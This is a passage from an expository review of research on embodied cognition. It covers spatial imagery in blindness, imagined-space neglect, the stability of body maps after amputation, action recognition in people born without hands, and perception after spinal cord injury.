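People who could once see might keep their spatial imagery after losing their sight. Occelli and colleagues tested 20 people who had lost the ability to see shapes at ages from 6 to 50, and 20 sighted people of similar ages. Everyone memorised a four-by-four grid of letters, the blind group by touch and the sighted group by sight. After passing a test on the grid, they heard four letters at a time, imagined filling in those squares, and said whether the resulting shape was the same as the one before.

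The blind group was right 58% of the time and the sighted group 74%. Since guessing would give about 50%, the blind group was only a third as far above chance as the sighted group. People who lost their sight later did no better than those who lost it earlier (r = 0.12). The blind group's lower accuracy is evidence against the idea that blindness leaves spatial thinking unaffected, and it fits the weak embodied view.

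It is less clear what the blind group had lost. They had to remember one shape while building the next, and earlier studies found that keeping two patterns separate is particularly hard for people born blind. Many participants also had poor sight from birth, so their imagery may never have been typical. The blind group rated their everyday sense of direction at 69% of the maximum score, close to the sighted group's 73%.

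McCormick and Lange found that blind people's memories of their own lives are about as vivid as sighted people's. They think people born blind can probably also imagine whole scenes, but they know of no study that has tested this directly.

### Half of a square in Milan

Brain damage can have a stranger effect on imagined space. Bisiach and Luzzatti (1978), in *Unilateral neglect of representational space*, described two patients, I.G. and N.V., with damage to the right side of the brain. Both had unilateral neglect, so they failed to notice things on their left. Someone with this condition may eat only the food on the right half of a plate.

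According to Psychiatric Times, the patients knew Milan's Piazza del Duomo, a large square with the cathedral at one end. The researchers asked them to imagine standing across the square, facing the cathedral, and to describe what was there. The patients left out most of what would have been on their left. The researchers then asked them to imagine standing at the cathedral and looking back across the square. This time the patients left out many of the buildings they had described before and described ones they had missed.

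Poor eyesight cannot explain this, because the patients described the square from memory. If they had never seen one side properly, or had forgotten that side, the same buildings would have been missing from both descriptions. Complete blindness does not have this effect. When Kelli used her map, the basket was sometimes to her left and sometimes to her right, and she usually found it.

Bisiach, Capitani and colleagues (1981), in *Brain and conscious representation of outside reality*, found the same problem in more patients with neglect. They proposed that the damage had disturbed the left half of the mental space in which people lay out an image. They rejected the idea that the image was complete but patients did not inspect its left side.

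Most patients who neglect their left side can still describe both halves of a remembered place. Bartolomeo, D'Erme and Gainotti (1994), in *The relationship between visuospatial and representational neglect*, found neglect of imagined space only in people with right-sided brain damage, and always together with neglect of real space. They thought the two probably had a common cause, and that attention drawn too strongly to the right played a large part. But neuropsychologists later described patients who neglected only imagined space. *In search of the disappeared half of it*, a review of studies published up to 2013, concluded that the nature of the condition and the brain areas responsible were still unclear.

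The two Milan patients still knew both sides of the square, since each patient's two descriptions together covered much of it. Their map-like knowledge had apparently survived, but they could not fully use it when they imagined the square from a particular viewpoint. Their bodies were in the same place for both descriptions.

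## Arm amputation: the brain's map of a missing hand

Most people who lose an arm can still feel it. The missing hand may itch, ache or seem stuck in one position, and many people feel that they can open and close it at will. The French surgeon Ambroise Paré described these phantom limbs in the sixteenth century, according to the journal column *Pandora's Box* (2025). *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination* (Collins, McKean and colleagues, 2017) reports that almost all amputees have phantom sensations and more than 80% have phantom pain, such as cramps or electric shocks.

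The strong embodied view is consistent with amputees keeping concepts such as grasping, as long as their brains can still simulate the missing hand. For decades it seemed doubtful that they could, because textbooks taught that other body parts take over the hand's region of the brain.

### How the takeover theory arose

The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip running down each side of the brain, processes touch. It contains a cortical body map, in which each body part has its own region. From top to bottom, the regions are for the feet, legs, trunk, arm, hand and face.

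In 1984 Michael Merzenich and colleagues amputated fingers from adult monkeys and found that the brain region for the missing finger began to respond to touches on neighbouring fingers. In 1991 Tim Pons and colleagues studied monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm and found that the hand region responded to touches on the face. These responses were much weaker than those in the face's own region, as Makin and Flor (2020) point out in *Brain (re)organisation following amputation*.

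Scans of human amputees seemed to show a similar shift, with the area that responds to the lips lying closer to the hand region on the side of the brain that had served the missing hand. In 1995 Herta Flor and colleagues reported that amputees with a larger shift had worse phantom pain. The correlation was also strong in a later group of ten amputees that Makin and Flor describe (r = −0.79 between pain and the distance from the lips' area to the thumb's). Therapists began to treat phantom pain by trying to reverse the shift, for example by having patients watch their remaining hand move in a mirror, where it looked like the missing one.

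But the shift was small. In one study it averaged 8 millimetres, whereas the hand region lies about 63 millimetres from the lip region. In *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, Makin and colleagues (2015) also found no link between the shift and phantom pain.

Some amputees feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. Researchers often took this as a sign that the face had taken over the hand's region of the brain. Collins and colleagues brushed the faces of 19 people with a cotton swab, and eight felt it in the missing limb. One of the eight had been born without the limb. Two felt it whichever side of the face the researchers brushed, although each side of the brain mainly processes touch from the opposite side of the body. When the eight brushed their own faces, six no longer felt anything in the missing limb. A simple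 takeover of the hand region does not readily explain these findings.

Nearly all the human studies compared amputees with other people, or one side of an amputee's brain with the other. Neither comparison can show that a map changed, because these studies had no scans from before the amputation.

### Three people scanned before and after surgery

In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned people's brains before and after surgery. Over seven years they recruited 18 people who were about to lose a hand, but illness, surgical complications and withdrawals left only three who completed the study. The team scanned each of them twice before surgery and again three and six months afterwards, then scanned one after a year and a half and another after five years. They also scanned sixteen people with both arms four times over a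 similar period to measure how much a map normally varies.

In the scanner, the participants tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips or curled their toes. After surgery, they tried to tap the fingers of the phantom hand. Their stump muscles contracted as they tried, and the sensorimotor cortex was more active than when they only imagined moving the hand. This suggests that they were sending real movement commands to the missing hand.

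To find out whether the map had moved, the team divided the somatosensory strip into 49 numbered segments and calculated a centre of gravity for each body part:

centre = sum of (segment number × activity) / sum of activity

If finger movements produce activity of 1, 2 and 1 in segments 20, 21 and 22, the centre is (20 + 42 + 22) / 4, or 21. If the activity in segment 22 later rises to 3, the centre moves to (20 + 42 + 66) / 6, or about 21.3. Over six months, the centres for the amputees' hands and individual fingers moved no more than is normal for people with both arms.

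The centre of activity could stay in the same place while the fine pattern changed, so the team also compared the patterns for each finger before and after surgery. They then trained a computer program, called a classifier, to tell two fingers apart by the activity they produced before the operation. They tested whether it could identify which of the same two fingers, now phantoms, the person was trying to move after the operation, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The team repeated this for all ten pairs of fingers, and also trained the classifier on phantom movements and tested it on real ones.

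| Participant | Reason for amputation | Correlation between real and phantom finger patterns at six months | Last scan after surgery | Classifier accuracy at last scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Malformed blood vessels | 0.68–0.90 | 1.5 years | 90% |
| P2 | Slow-growing tumour | 0.80–0.85 | 5 years | 67% |
| P3 | Repeated bone fractures caused by a rare syndrome | 0.88–0.91 | 6 months | 89% |

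The phantom fingers therefore produced much the same patterns as the real ones had. P2's 67% is well above chance but much lower than the other two results. Earlier operations had left P2 with poor control of the fingers, and even before the amputation the classifier had more trouble telling them apart. The five-year gap may also have lowered the score, since scanners and people change over time. Schone and colleagues had no scans of two-handed people taken that far apart, so they could not measure this effect.

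The map of the missing hand lost a little detail. In P2 and P3, the patterns for different fingers were less distinct at the last scan than before surgery. At six months, P1 and P2 also had less distinct patterns for the missing hand than for the remaining one, by more than the usual difference between people's hands. These results came from many separate tests without a correction for their number, so some may be due to chance.

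The lip map did not move into the hand region. The difference between P2's lip and thumb patterns was unusual at six months, but not at five years. The team also compared the three participants with 26 people who had lost an arm or hand an average of 23.5 years earlier. The two groups had similar hand and lip maps, so it is unlikely that the lip map takes over the hand region over decades.

### Why the monkey studies gave a different answer

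The monkey researchers assigned each spot in the cortex to whichever body part produced the strongest response there. If a spot responds to the hand with a strength of 10, the lips with 2 and the feet with 1, it counts as part of the hand region. Once the hand is gone, researchers can't touch it to test for a response, so the spot counts as part of the lips' region even though its response to the lips is still 2. Schone's team showed that leaving the phantom hand out of their own analysis produced the same bias.

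Hunter Schone says in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025) that the monkeys' hand regions already responded weakly to neighbouring fingers, and that the amputation merely revealed these responses. Ben Godde, a neuroscientist at Constructor University, agrees that the connections existed beforehand, but says the cortex has still reorganised in function if the loss of input changes how cells respond.

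The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as reorganisation. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, use the word only when a brain region gains a new ability, so they don't count the strengthening of an old connection. They describe an experiment on mice in which researchers destroyed the patch of cortex for one whisker. Some cells in neighbouring patches already responded to that whisker, and these could come to respond more strongly, but no other cells began responding to it.

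### What the three cases leave open

Godde also objected that Schone's team mapped movement, whereas the monkey researchers mapped touch, and a map of touch might still change. Tamar Makin, who led the study, replied that moving the lips also stimulates touch receptors, so a shift in the lips' area should have shown up. That answers the objection for the lips, but it can't settle what would happen if someone could touch the missing hand. Godde also suggested that the participants' diseased arms might have altered their maps before the first scan, but their hand activity before surgery was normal in most respects, except for P2's fingers.

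The brain may also still receive signals from the nerves that served the missing hand. Juan de los Reyes Aguilar, a neurophysiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The "body map" integrated into the brain does not change* (2025), points out that the sensory nerve cells survive an amputation. P1's surgeons had attached the cut nerves to other muscles or to grafts. Schone and colleagues think that the brain's own movement commands can maintain the map, but all three participants had working stump muscles, which could have sent signals back to the brain. All three also had vivid phantoms, so the results may not apply to the minority of amputees who feel no phantom.

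De los Reyes Aguilar also notes that the participants' pain changed. For two of them it stayed the same or got worse, and the sensation changed from burning to cold pricks and itching. So something in the nerves or brain had changed, even if the brain's map of the hand had not.

Three participants are also too few to rule out small changes. The team compared each amputee with the 16 two-handed people using Crawford and Howell's test. If amputation reduced the detail in each amputee's finger map by one standard deviation, a two-tailed version of that test would miss the loss in all three about 60% of the time. For a loss of two standard deviations, that figure falls to about 18%. The study is therefore good evidence against a large-scale takeover but weaker evidence that nothing changed.

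A young child's map may be easier to alter than an adult's. Gaetz, Dockstader and colleagues (2023), in *Somatosensory and motor representations following bilateral transplants of the hands*, followed a boy who had lost both hands at about two. When he received new hands at eight, touches on his lip activated the hand region. Two years later, the response had moved to the usual place for the lip. He is a single case, and an infection had injured parts of his brain.

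Schone and colleagues acknowledge that remapping occurs in children, but the study they cite tested children born without a hand, so it does not show what happens when a child loses one. The study has since been published as *Global remapping of the sensory homunculus emerges early in childhood development* (Tucciarelli, Bird and colleagues, 2026).

Nerve injuries show that an adult's map can change too. When surgeons repair a cut nerve in the hand, the fibres grow back without guidance and may end up in the wrong finger. In *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026) vibrated the fingertips of 21 people with repaired nerves and 30 uninjured people. The patients' finger maps were distorted, particularly around the middle finger. Unlike Schone's team, Weber and colleagues mapped touch, so their results support Godde's view that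 touch maps can change.

However, Weber and colleagues think the cortex itself may have stayed much the same while the regrown nerves sent it scrambled signals. This would explain why maps stay stable after amputation, when the cortex gets no signals from the hand. It would not explain why the patients' uninjured hands also had slightly unusual maps, which might reflect a change in how they used both hands. The researchers found no reliable link between a distorted map and mistakes in locating a touch.

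The hand map could also stay stable while other maps change. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance*, a study of two amputees, found that the motor map of the stump was unusually large and became more normal as magnetic stimulation reduced their pain. The paper favours the older theory. Schone's team concentrated on the hand and lips, so their results do not rule out growth in the stump's map. But a study of two people cannot show whether the change in the map relieved the pain or resulted from the relief.

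### Judging pictures of hands and imagining movement

The brain could use the surviving map to simulate the missing hand in detail, but the scans do not show that it does so when someone thinks about grasping. The classifier identified attempts to move, and the same cortex was less active when participants only imagined moving.

Tests of thinking about hands give mixed results. In one common task, people decide whether a picture shows a left or a right hand. They usually take longer when the pictured hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own, which suggests that they imagine moving their hand to match it. In 2004 Daniele Nico, Angela Sirigu and colleagues reported that people who had lost an arm were slower and made more mistakes than people with both arms, especially if they had lost their dominant arm. The weak embodied view predicts this kind of modest impairment.

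But in 2020 Roni Maimon-Mor, Makin and colleagues found that amputees did about as well as two-handed people. Those who had more difficulty moving the phantom hand were slower at the task. If poor control of the phantom slows the judgements, differences in control could help explain why the two studies disagree. But the correlation doesn't establish this, because something else may cause both the poor control and the slower judgements.

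After an amputation, people seem to keep the ability to imagine a movement better than the ability to make one with the phantom limb. In 2012 Estelle Raffin, Pascal Giraux and Karen Reilly asked 19 people who had lost an arm or hand to move the phantom at some times and only imagine moving it at others. The participants could tell the two apart, and their stump muscles were active only when they tried to move the phantom. Phantom movements were slower than normal, but imagined movements were not.

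### Dreams and memories

In 2008 Theo Mulder and colleagues reported that many amputees still dreamed of an intact body an average of 12 years after losing a limb. In a 2015 survey of more than 3,000 amputees, Robin Bekrater-Bodmann and colleagues found that those with pain after the amputation were more likely to recall dreaming of themselves without the limb. Pain may keep them thinking about the loss, or they may remember such dreams better.

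Amputees who dream of having an intact body may be drawing on decades of visual memories of having two arms, rather than on the brain's touch and movement maps. Similarly, someone who went blind as an adult can still dream of faces.

Losing an arm clearly does not cause amnesia like Molaison's, but families and doctors might not notice if memories of playing the piano or holding a baby became slightly less detailed. Schone's study was an obvious opportunity to check, but it did not test for this. The participants were in pain and distress before surgery, so the team mainly used scans and questionnaires, plus a task in which participants wrapped a present.

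There is some reason to expect that losing a hand has a small effect on memory. In 2007 Katinka Dijkstra, Michael Kaschak and Rolf Zwaan found that healthy people recalled events from their lives faster when they took up a posture like the one they had been in at the time. An amputee can no longer put the missing hand in position, though a phantom hand might serve the same purpose. A fair test would compare amputees' memories that involved the missing hand with their other memories from the same years. Comparing their overall memory scores with other people's would be less informative, because an accident that leads to amputation can also injure the brain, and pain and poor sleep can impair memory.

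## People born without hands: understanding actions they cannot perform

People born without hands are a better test than amputees of motor simulation, the theory that people understand an action by unconsciously imitating it. An amputee who watches someone play the guitar may still be able to simulate the movement, because the brain keeps its map of the missing hand. Someone born without hands has never made that movement and probably has no such map, because the part of the motor cortex that would normally control the hand seems to serve neighbouring body parts instead.

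The theory grew out of work on monkeys. In the 1990s Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues in Parma discovered mirror neurons, cells in motor areas that become active both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. In 2001 they proposed that seeing a movement triggers the motor commands the observer would use to make it, and that the observer recognises the action because they know what action those commands produce. Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) note that some researchers think this simulation is enough for understanding. Rizzolatti later accepted that people can also recognise actions by sight alone, but he held that they understand an action immediately only when they match it to their own motor commands. If he is right, people who have never had arms should find arm actions harder to recognise.

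### Mimes and moving dots

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, report eight experiments with people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. Despite some variability, these participants perceived, anticipated, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as people with typical arms. Both groups also saw a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, unless an arm could not comfortably have reached that point. Researchers had treated this bias as a sign of motor simulation.

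In one experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as cutting with scissors, without any objects. Participants saw the first third of a second of each mime, then longer and longer clips until they could name the action. All five participants born without typical arms did as well as the controls. Another experiment showed an actor only as 12 dots of light at the main joints. Three of the five did worse on arm actions than their results on other actions would predict. The other two did not, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision alone can be enough to recognize actions even in displays this sparse.

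They revised that conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). A new analysis suggested that the two successful participants did worse on arm actions, relative to other actions, than about 30% of people with arms, so having arms might still help. The researchers then tested three more people and compared all eight with the original 27 controls.

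| Test | Born without typical arms | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Filmed mimes: clips needed to name the action (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Dots: arm actions named, out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Dots: other actions named, out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| Same arm actions as in the dots test, filmed normally, out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Both groups needed about 0.9 seconds of film to recognise a mime. When the actions were shown as dots, the people born without typical arms did worse than the controls on arm actions but not on other actions, and the difference between the groups was statistically reliable (p = 0.008). The medians for dots leave out the eighth participant, who was also born without legs. She did worse than the controls on both kinds of action, as expected if imitation helps recognition.

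The participants named almost all of the arm actions from ordinary film, so they clearly knew them. But people born without arms have also never watched their own arms move, so part of their difficulty with the dots could be visual. Five of the eight participants in the 2023 study had also taken part in the earlier one, so its result is not an independent replication.

These people also differed more than the phrase "born without arms" suggests. One has working hands attached just below the shoulders, and three others have some fingers. Only four have no hands, so the others may have been able to imitate parts of some actions. However, two of the original five had no hands, and they also recognised the mimes normally.

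### How imitation could help without being necessary

People born without hands could still recognise the mimes, which suggests that people do not have to imitate an action to recognise it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza propose that observers usually match what they see to a stored description of how a familiar action looks. When the display is too sparse or strange for a quick match, imitation may help. Silently repeating a movement could keep it in mind for longer, as repeating a phone number does, and the observer might then recognise the action from the movement they are rehearsing. Some people who can no longer recognise letters by sight read in a similar way, by tracing the shapes.

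The first idea fits an earlier finding that people born without arms are worse than others at remembering hand postures for a few seconds. In Ostarek and Bottini's terms, motor simulation is not strictly necessary for recognising actions, but it may be functionally relevant when recognition is difficult. Nobody has yet shown that this group has the same trouble in daily life, for example when a crowd partly hides someone waving.

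One clear case is enough to show that imitation is not necessary for understanding an action, so the small samples matter mainly when asking whether it helps a little. The original five people were too few to answer that, and researchers would need many more.

### Verbs for actions a person has never performed

The theory also applies to words, although motor cortex activity when someone reads a verb may be only a by-product of understanding it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019), in *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, tested two people who had performed some everyday actions but not others. One was a man with no left arm and a very short right arm, who wrote, typed and ate with his feet but could not use a hammer or a saw. The other was a woman with shortened arms who could drive but could not use a needle or a shovel.

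They and 20 controls saw 298 French verbs, one at a time, and decided as fast as possible whether each described a concrete or an abstract action. Afterwards, everyone said which of the concrete actions they had ever performed. The researchers kept only the verbs for actions that all the relevant controls had performed. The man had performed 116 of these actions and never performed 40, while the woman had performed 130 and never performed 28.

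To combine speed and accuracy, the researchers divided each person's average response time by the proportion of correct answers. Someone who averaged 900 milliseconds and got 90% right would score 1,000, and higher scores are worse. If having performed an action helps people understand the verb, the two participants should have had an unusually large advantage for verbs for actions they had performed. The controls show how much of any advantage comes from the words themselves.

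Neither participant had an unusually large advantage. An estimated 64% of people with typical arms would have a larger advantage than the man, and 33% a larger one than the woman. But the 95% intervals around these estimates were very wide (27% to 92% for the man and 4% to 75% for the woman), so the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit from experience. The task may also have been too easy to reveal one, since people hardly need to know how shovelling feels to judge that it is concrete. The researchers defend the task by pointing out that people retrieve motor information during it and usually respond faster to words that call up more knowledge.

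Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that concepts of actions consist of abstract information, a position close to the disembodied view. Their results do not establish this, because both participants could have seen other people shovelling and may have simulated the sight of it. People with hands may rely on vision too. Ostarek and Bottini cite a meta-analysis of brain scans in which thinking about actions consistently activated areas near those that process visual motion, but not the motor areas.

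### Judging left and right hands

Researchers have also given people born without hands the task they gave amputees, telling left hands from right in pictures. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* (2012) describes D.C., a man born without typical arms, who was as fast and accurate as the controls. Like them, he was slower when the pictured hand was in an awkward position, though he had never had to put a hand in one. So this slowing, which researchers have long taken as evidence that people imagine moving their own hand, can arise in another way. D.C. also took part in the 2016 experiments and is the man in the verb study, so several results in this field depend partly on one person.

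In the larger study of amputees, *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) showed 48 photographs of hands to 17 people born with one hand, 16 amputees and 21 people with two hands. The amputees did about as well as the two-handed people, but those born with one hand were slower than the two-handed people when the posture was difficult. They also made more mistakes with pictures of the hand they had than with pictures of the one they lacked, which seems the opposite of what one would expect.

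The researchers used a computer model to show how this could happen. In the model, a two-handed person compares the picture with both hands at once and chooses the better match. Someone born with one hand can compare it only with that hand. If they run out of time before finding a match, they may conclude that the picture shows the other hand, even when it shows the one they have. The model reproduced the groups' average speeds and accuracy, but the researchers had manually adjusted its settings to fit those results, so it shows only that the brain could work this way.

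The two studies may be compatible, because D.C. judged simpler postures, in which case difficulty would matter here as it did with the dots. But people with one hand need not perform like people with none, because they may rely on that hand for the task, while people with none have had to find another method from the start. Other results conflict more directly. Ostarek and Bottini cite a study in which people born with one or both hands missing were much slower than controls.

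Being born without a hand may also affect how people plan their own movements. Philip, Buckon and colleagues report in *Maturation and experience in action representation* that 14 people born without one hand had trouble choosing suitable grips for the intact hand as well as the missing one.

### Could the feet replace the hands?

Many people born without arms use their feet for tasks that others do by hand, so they might understand a hand action by simulating it with their feet. In 2007 Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and colleagues found that when people born without hands watched hand actions, brain regions they used to move their feet and mouth became active.

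Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, scanned people as they reached for and grasped things. People with hands used either a hand or a foot, while those born without hands used a foot. Only four people born without hands took part, according to Rehab Management's *These Brain Insights Could Lead to Prostheses Improvements*. They mattered to the study because people who have never had hands are much less likely to imagine using a hand while reaching with a foot, as a person with hands might.

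The primary motor and touch areas responded most to the hand in people with hands and to the foot in people without them. Higher motor areas, including parts of the premotor and parietal cortex, distinguished reaching from grasping whichever body part performed them. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* reports that a 2025 study by the same laboratory found a similar division for tool use. The brain may also represent watched actions in a way that does not depend on the body part. *Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part*, a conference abstract, describes shared responses when seven people born without hands and 18 controls only watched tool use by hand and by foot.

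Vannuscorps and Caramazza argue that simulation with the feet cannot explain how someone recognises a hand action, because the observer must already know what the action is to choose the matching foot movement. This argument is strong against the idea that people copy each movement, but weaker if the higher motor areas can detect a grasp before the observer has fully recognised the action. *Action Observation and Effector Independency* reports that when people with hands watched someone grasp an object with a foot, mouth, elbow or knee, the brain's pathway to their own hand muscles became more excitable. This suggests that the motor system can respond to the goal of an action even when an unusual body part performs it, though the response could also come after recognition.

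People born with facial paralysis provide clearer evidence, because no other body part can smile. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some of them recognise expressions as well as anyone else. The paper adds that they may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate, so their performance shows what vision can achieve but not how most people recognise a smile.

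### Phantom limbs from birth

Another objection is that some people born without hands might still be able to simulate hand actions, because people can feel limbs they have never had. In 1997 Ronald Melzack and colleagues reported phantom limbs in about a fifth of people born with part of a limb missing. A woman known as A.Z., born without forearms or legs, had vivid phantoms of all four limbs. In 2000 Peter Brugger and colleagues found that when she moved her phantom hands, her premotor and parietal cortex became active but her primary motor and touch areas did not.

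In 2005 Marco Funk, Maggie Shiffrar and Brugger compared A.Z. with C.L., a man born without arms who had no phantoms. They alternated pictures of a hand in two positions, so that the hand seemed to move between them. At slower speeds, people with hands tend to see it take a path that a real arm could follow, and so did A.Z. C.L. saw it take the shortest path, even when no arm could follow it. This suggests that a phantom can affect how someone sees other people's movements. But the study compared only two people, and its result does not fit easily with the 2016 experiments, in which people without phantoms were sensitive to what an arm can do.

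Phantom limbs cannot easily explain the results for mimed actions and verbs, because none of those participants had ever felt one. The 17 people born with one hand in the study by Maimon-Mor and colleagues had never felt one either.

A person may also have some ability to command a missing hand without feeling a phantom. In *Moving a missing hand*, Fitzgerald, Battraw and colleagues (2024) found that children born without a hand can produce the muscle patterns for different grasps in what remains of the forearm. Those children have one typical hand and most of the other arm, so they may have learned the patterns from the hand they have. The finding is weaker evidence about people with no arms, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone born without a hand lacks any motor plan for it.

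### When brain damage impairs action

Many people with Parkinson's disease, motor neuron disease or apraxia have trouble understanding actions or action words. Apraxia is a loss of skilled action, often after a stroke, in people whose basic movement and sensation are intact. Someone with it may be strong enough to hold a toothbrush but unable to show how to use one.

The most striking evidence for motor simulation comes from a 2008 study of apraxia by Mariella Pazzaglia, Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues. They asked patients with damage to the left side of the brain to match sounds to pictures of actions. Patients with limb apraxia had particular trouble with the sounds of hand actions, and those with mouth and face apraxia with the sounds of mouth actions. General confusion or poor hearing would not produce this double dissociation. But the damage may have destroyed knowledge about each kind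 of action that people need both to perform it and to recognise it, in which case patients would fail at both even if recognition involved no motor simulation.

The evidence from Parkinson's disease is mixed. Ostarek and Bottini cite one study in which patients struggled most with words for actions involving their worst-affected limbs, a pattern that a general decline in thinking would not explain. But the most tightly controlled study of action language in the disease found no deficit. The evidence from motor neuron disease is harder to interpret. In 2001 Thomas Bak and colleagues linked poor understanding of verbs to damage in Brodmann areas 44 and 45, but their patients also had dementia and language loss, and those areas are important for language as well as action.

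Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe the strongest case on the other side, a patient called J.R. Over three years, J.R. found it increasingly difficult to perform actions as a disease shrank the basal ganglia and the motor, premotor and parietal areas on both sides of the brain. J.R. still recognised other people's actions as accurately and quickly as healthy people did. The speed matters because many earlier studies set no time limit, so their patients could have succeeded by some other, slower method. J.R. had also used typical hands for most of a lifetime, so unusual development from birth cannot easily explain the result.

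J.R.'s case is evidence against the strong embodied view, although the shrunken areas may still have worked well enough to support recognition, or J.R. may have relied on vision. Ostarek and Bottini explain that two accounts fit a patient who understands actions but cannot perform them. In the first, performing and understanding may depend on separate systems that lie close together, so damage often affects both. In the second, the motor system may normally contribute to understanding, but some patients can use other information when it fails.

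They also describe a study in which patients with small lesions near the hand area of the motor cortex were less accurate than usual at telling left hands from right, but not at naming actions or judging which ones were related in meaning. The study did not report response times, so the patients may have been slower to answer.

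## Spinal cord injury: thought and feeling when the brain is cut off from the body

A complete spinal cord injury stops signals from passing between the brain and everything below the injury. The person can no longer feel or move those parts, but the body keeps its shape and the brain is left intact. Damage in the neck usually causes tetraplegia, which affects the arms, legs and trunk. Damage lower down causes paraplegia, which spares the arms. If thinking depends on signals from the body, the effect should be clearer in people with these injuries than in amputees, who have lost the signals from only one limb.

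Even a high injury leaves some connections between the brain and the body. The nerves of the face, eyes, ears and mouth do not pass through the spinal cord, and neither does the vagus nerve, which links the brain to the heart, lungs and gut. The vagus carries a substantial part of the sensation from the inner organs (Slovenko, Musienko and Sysoeva, 2026, *Conceptualizing the studies of time perception in spinal cord injury*). Someone with a broken neck can still feel a clenched jaw or a lump in the throat.

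A fall or car crash that breaks someone's neck can also injure their head. This weakens Moro and colleagues' argument that changes in thinking after a spinal injury must come from the lost signals because the brain is undamaged. In 2008 Stephen Macciocchi and colleagues examined about 200 people with spinal cord injuries from accidents and found that 60% also had a brain injury, usually a mild one. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* (2022) cites evidence that 60% of people with spinal injuries have some cognitive impairment, for example in attention or processing speed. Missed head injuries could account for some of this, as could pain, medication, low blood pressure or depression. Changes in thinking that involve only the paralysed body parts are better evidence for an effect of lost signals, because a blow to the head would be unlikely to cause them.

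### Imagining movement and watching others move

People with paraplegia often have trouble imagining leg movements. According to Moro and colleagues, this happens when they imagine making the movement themselves. When they imagine watching it from outside, they do as well as other people and say they rely on memory.

People with paraplegia can walk in their dreams. In 2011 Saurat and colleagues collected dreams for six weeks from 15 people with paraplegia, five of whom had been paralysed from birth. Fourteen of the 15 dreamed of moving their legs at will, and they dreamed of walking about as often as people who could walk. So the brain can apparently produce an experience of walking without signals from the legs, even in people who have never walked.

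Spinal injury also affects how people see others move. Roberto Arrighi and colleagues reported in 2011 that patients were nearly three times less sensitive than healthy people to walking figures made of moving dots. They were also about 40% less sensitive to simple movement in one direction, so part of the problem was not specific to walking.

Pernigo and colleagues showed participants a picture of a young man in action, then asked them to pick the identical picture from a pair. The two pictures differed in either the upper or the lower body. People with paraplegia did worse than healthy people only when the difference was in the lower body. Moro and colleagues conclude that people use their own sensory and motor systems even for a purely visual task. Another possible explanation is that people who no longer use their legs pay less attention to other people's legs.

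New skills can improve perception too. In another experiment, people watched the start of videos in which someone in a wheelchair or on rollerblades tried to get up a step, and predicted whether the person would succeed, fail or fall. People with paraplegia predicted the wheelchair videos better, and experienced skaters predicted the rollerblade videos better. Physiotherapists who worked with wheelchair users had average accuracy on both, which suggests that watching people use wheelchairs every day is not enough to improve these predictions.

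Some changes after spinal cord injury involve body parts that are not paralysed. In 2016 Bloch and colleagues asked people with paraplegia, whose hands worked normally, to press buttons in an order that repeated without their being told. Healthy people became faster at the repeated sequence, but the patients did not show this learning. Losing signals from the legs is unlikely to explain a failure to learn a sequence of finger movements. Molaison, who had lost much of his hippocampus, could still learn motor skills, so something else may have interfered with these patients' learning.

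All these experiments tested perception, imagery or skill. Moro and colleagues call for research on whether the changes extend to language. It remains unclear, for example, whether someone with paraplegia understands the word "kick" differently from other people.

### The space around the feet

The brain treats the space within reach of the body differently from space farther away. Scandola, Aglioti and colleagues (2020), in *Visuo-motor and interoceptive influences on peripersonal space representation following spinal cord injury*, measured this difference around the feet. Participants held a device in each hand that vibrated against either the index finger, at the top, or the thumb, at the bottom. They said which it was while ignoring a light that flashed above or below one of their feet. People answer more slowly when the light and the vibration disagree:

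effect of the light = response time when they disagree − response time when they agree

If someone takes 660 milliseconds when they disagree and 600 when they agree, the effect is 60 milliseconds. The effect is larger when the light is in space the brain treats as near the body.

An earlier study by the same group found that this near space shrank around the feet of people with complete paraplegia but stayed normal around their hands. The space around their feet returned after someone else moved their legs for 15 minutes. The brain could therefore still represent that space despite the loss of signals.

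The 2020 study investigated what caused the recovery. It included 19 people with complete paraplegia, 23 with incomplete injuries and 28 healthy people. Each of the two sessions had 14 people from each group. Participants wore a headset that showed legs moving or lying still, while the experimenters either moved the participants' own legs or left them alone. In both groups with paraplegia, the space around the feet recovered only when the experimenters moved their legs, whatever the video showed.

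This is puzzling in people who cannot feel their legs. Moro and colleagues think sensations from above the injury probably help. For example, moving someone's legs may also rock their trunk slightly. The result is good evidence that bodily signals affect how the brain represents nearby space, but those signals do not have to come from the legs.

A wheelchair can also affect how people judge space. In one study, when people with spinal injuries sat in their own wheelchair, they judged distances much as healthy people did, but not when they sat in one they had never used.

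### Owning one's body

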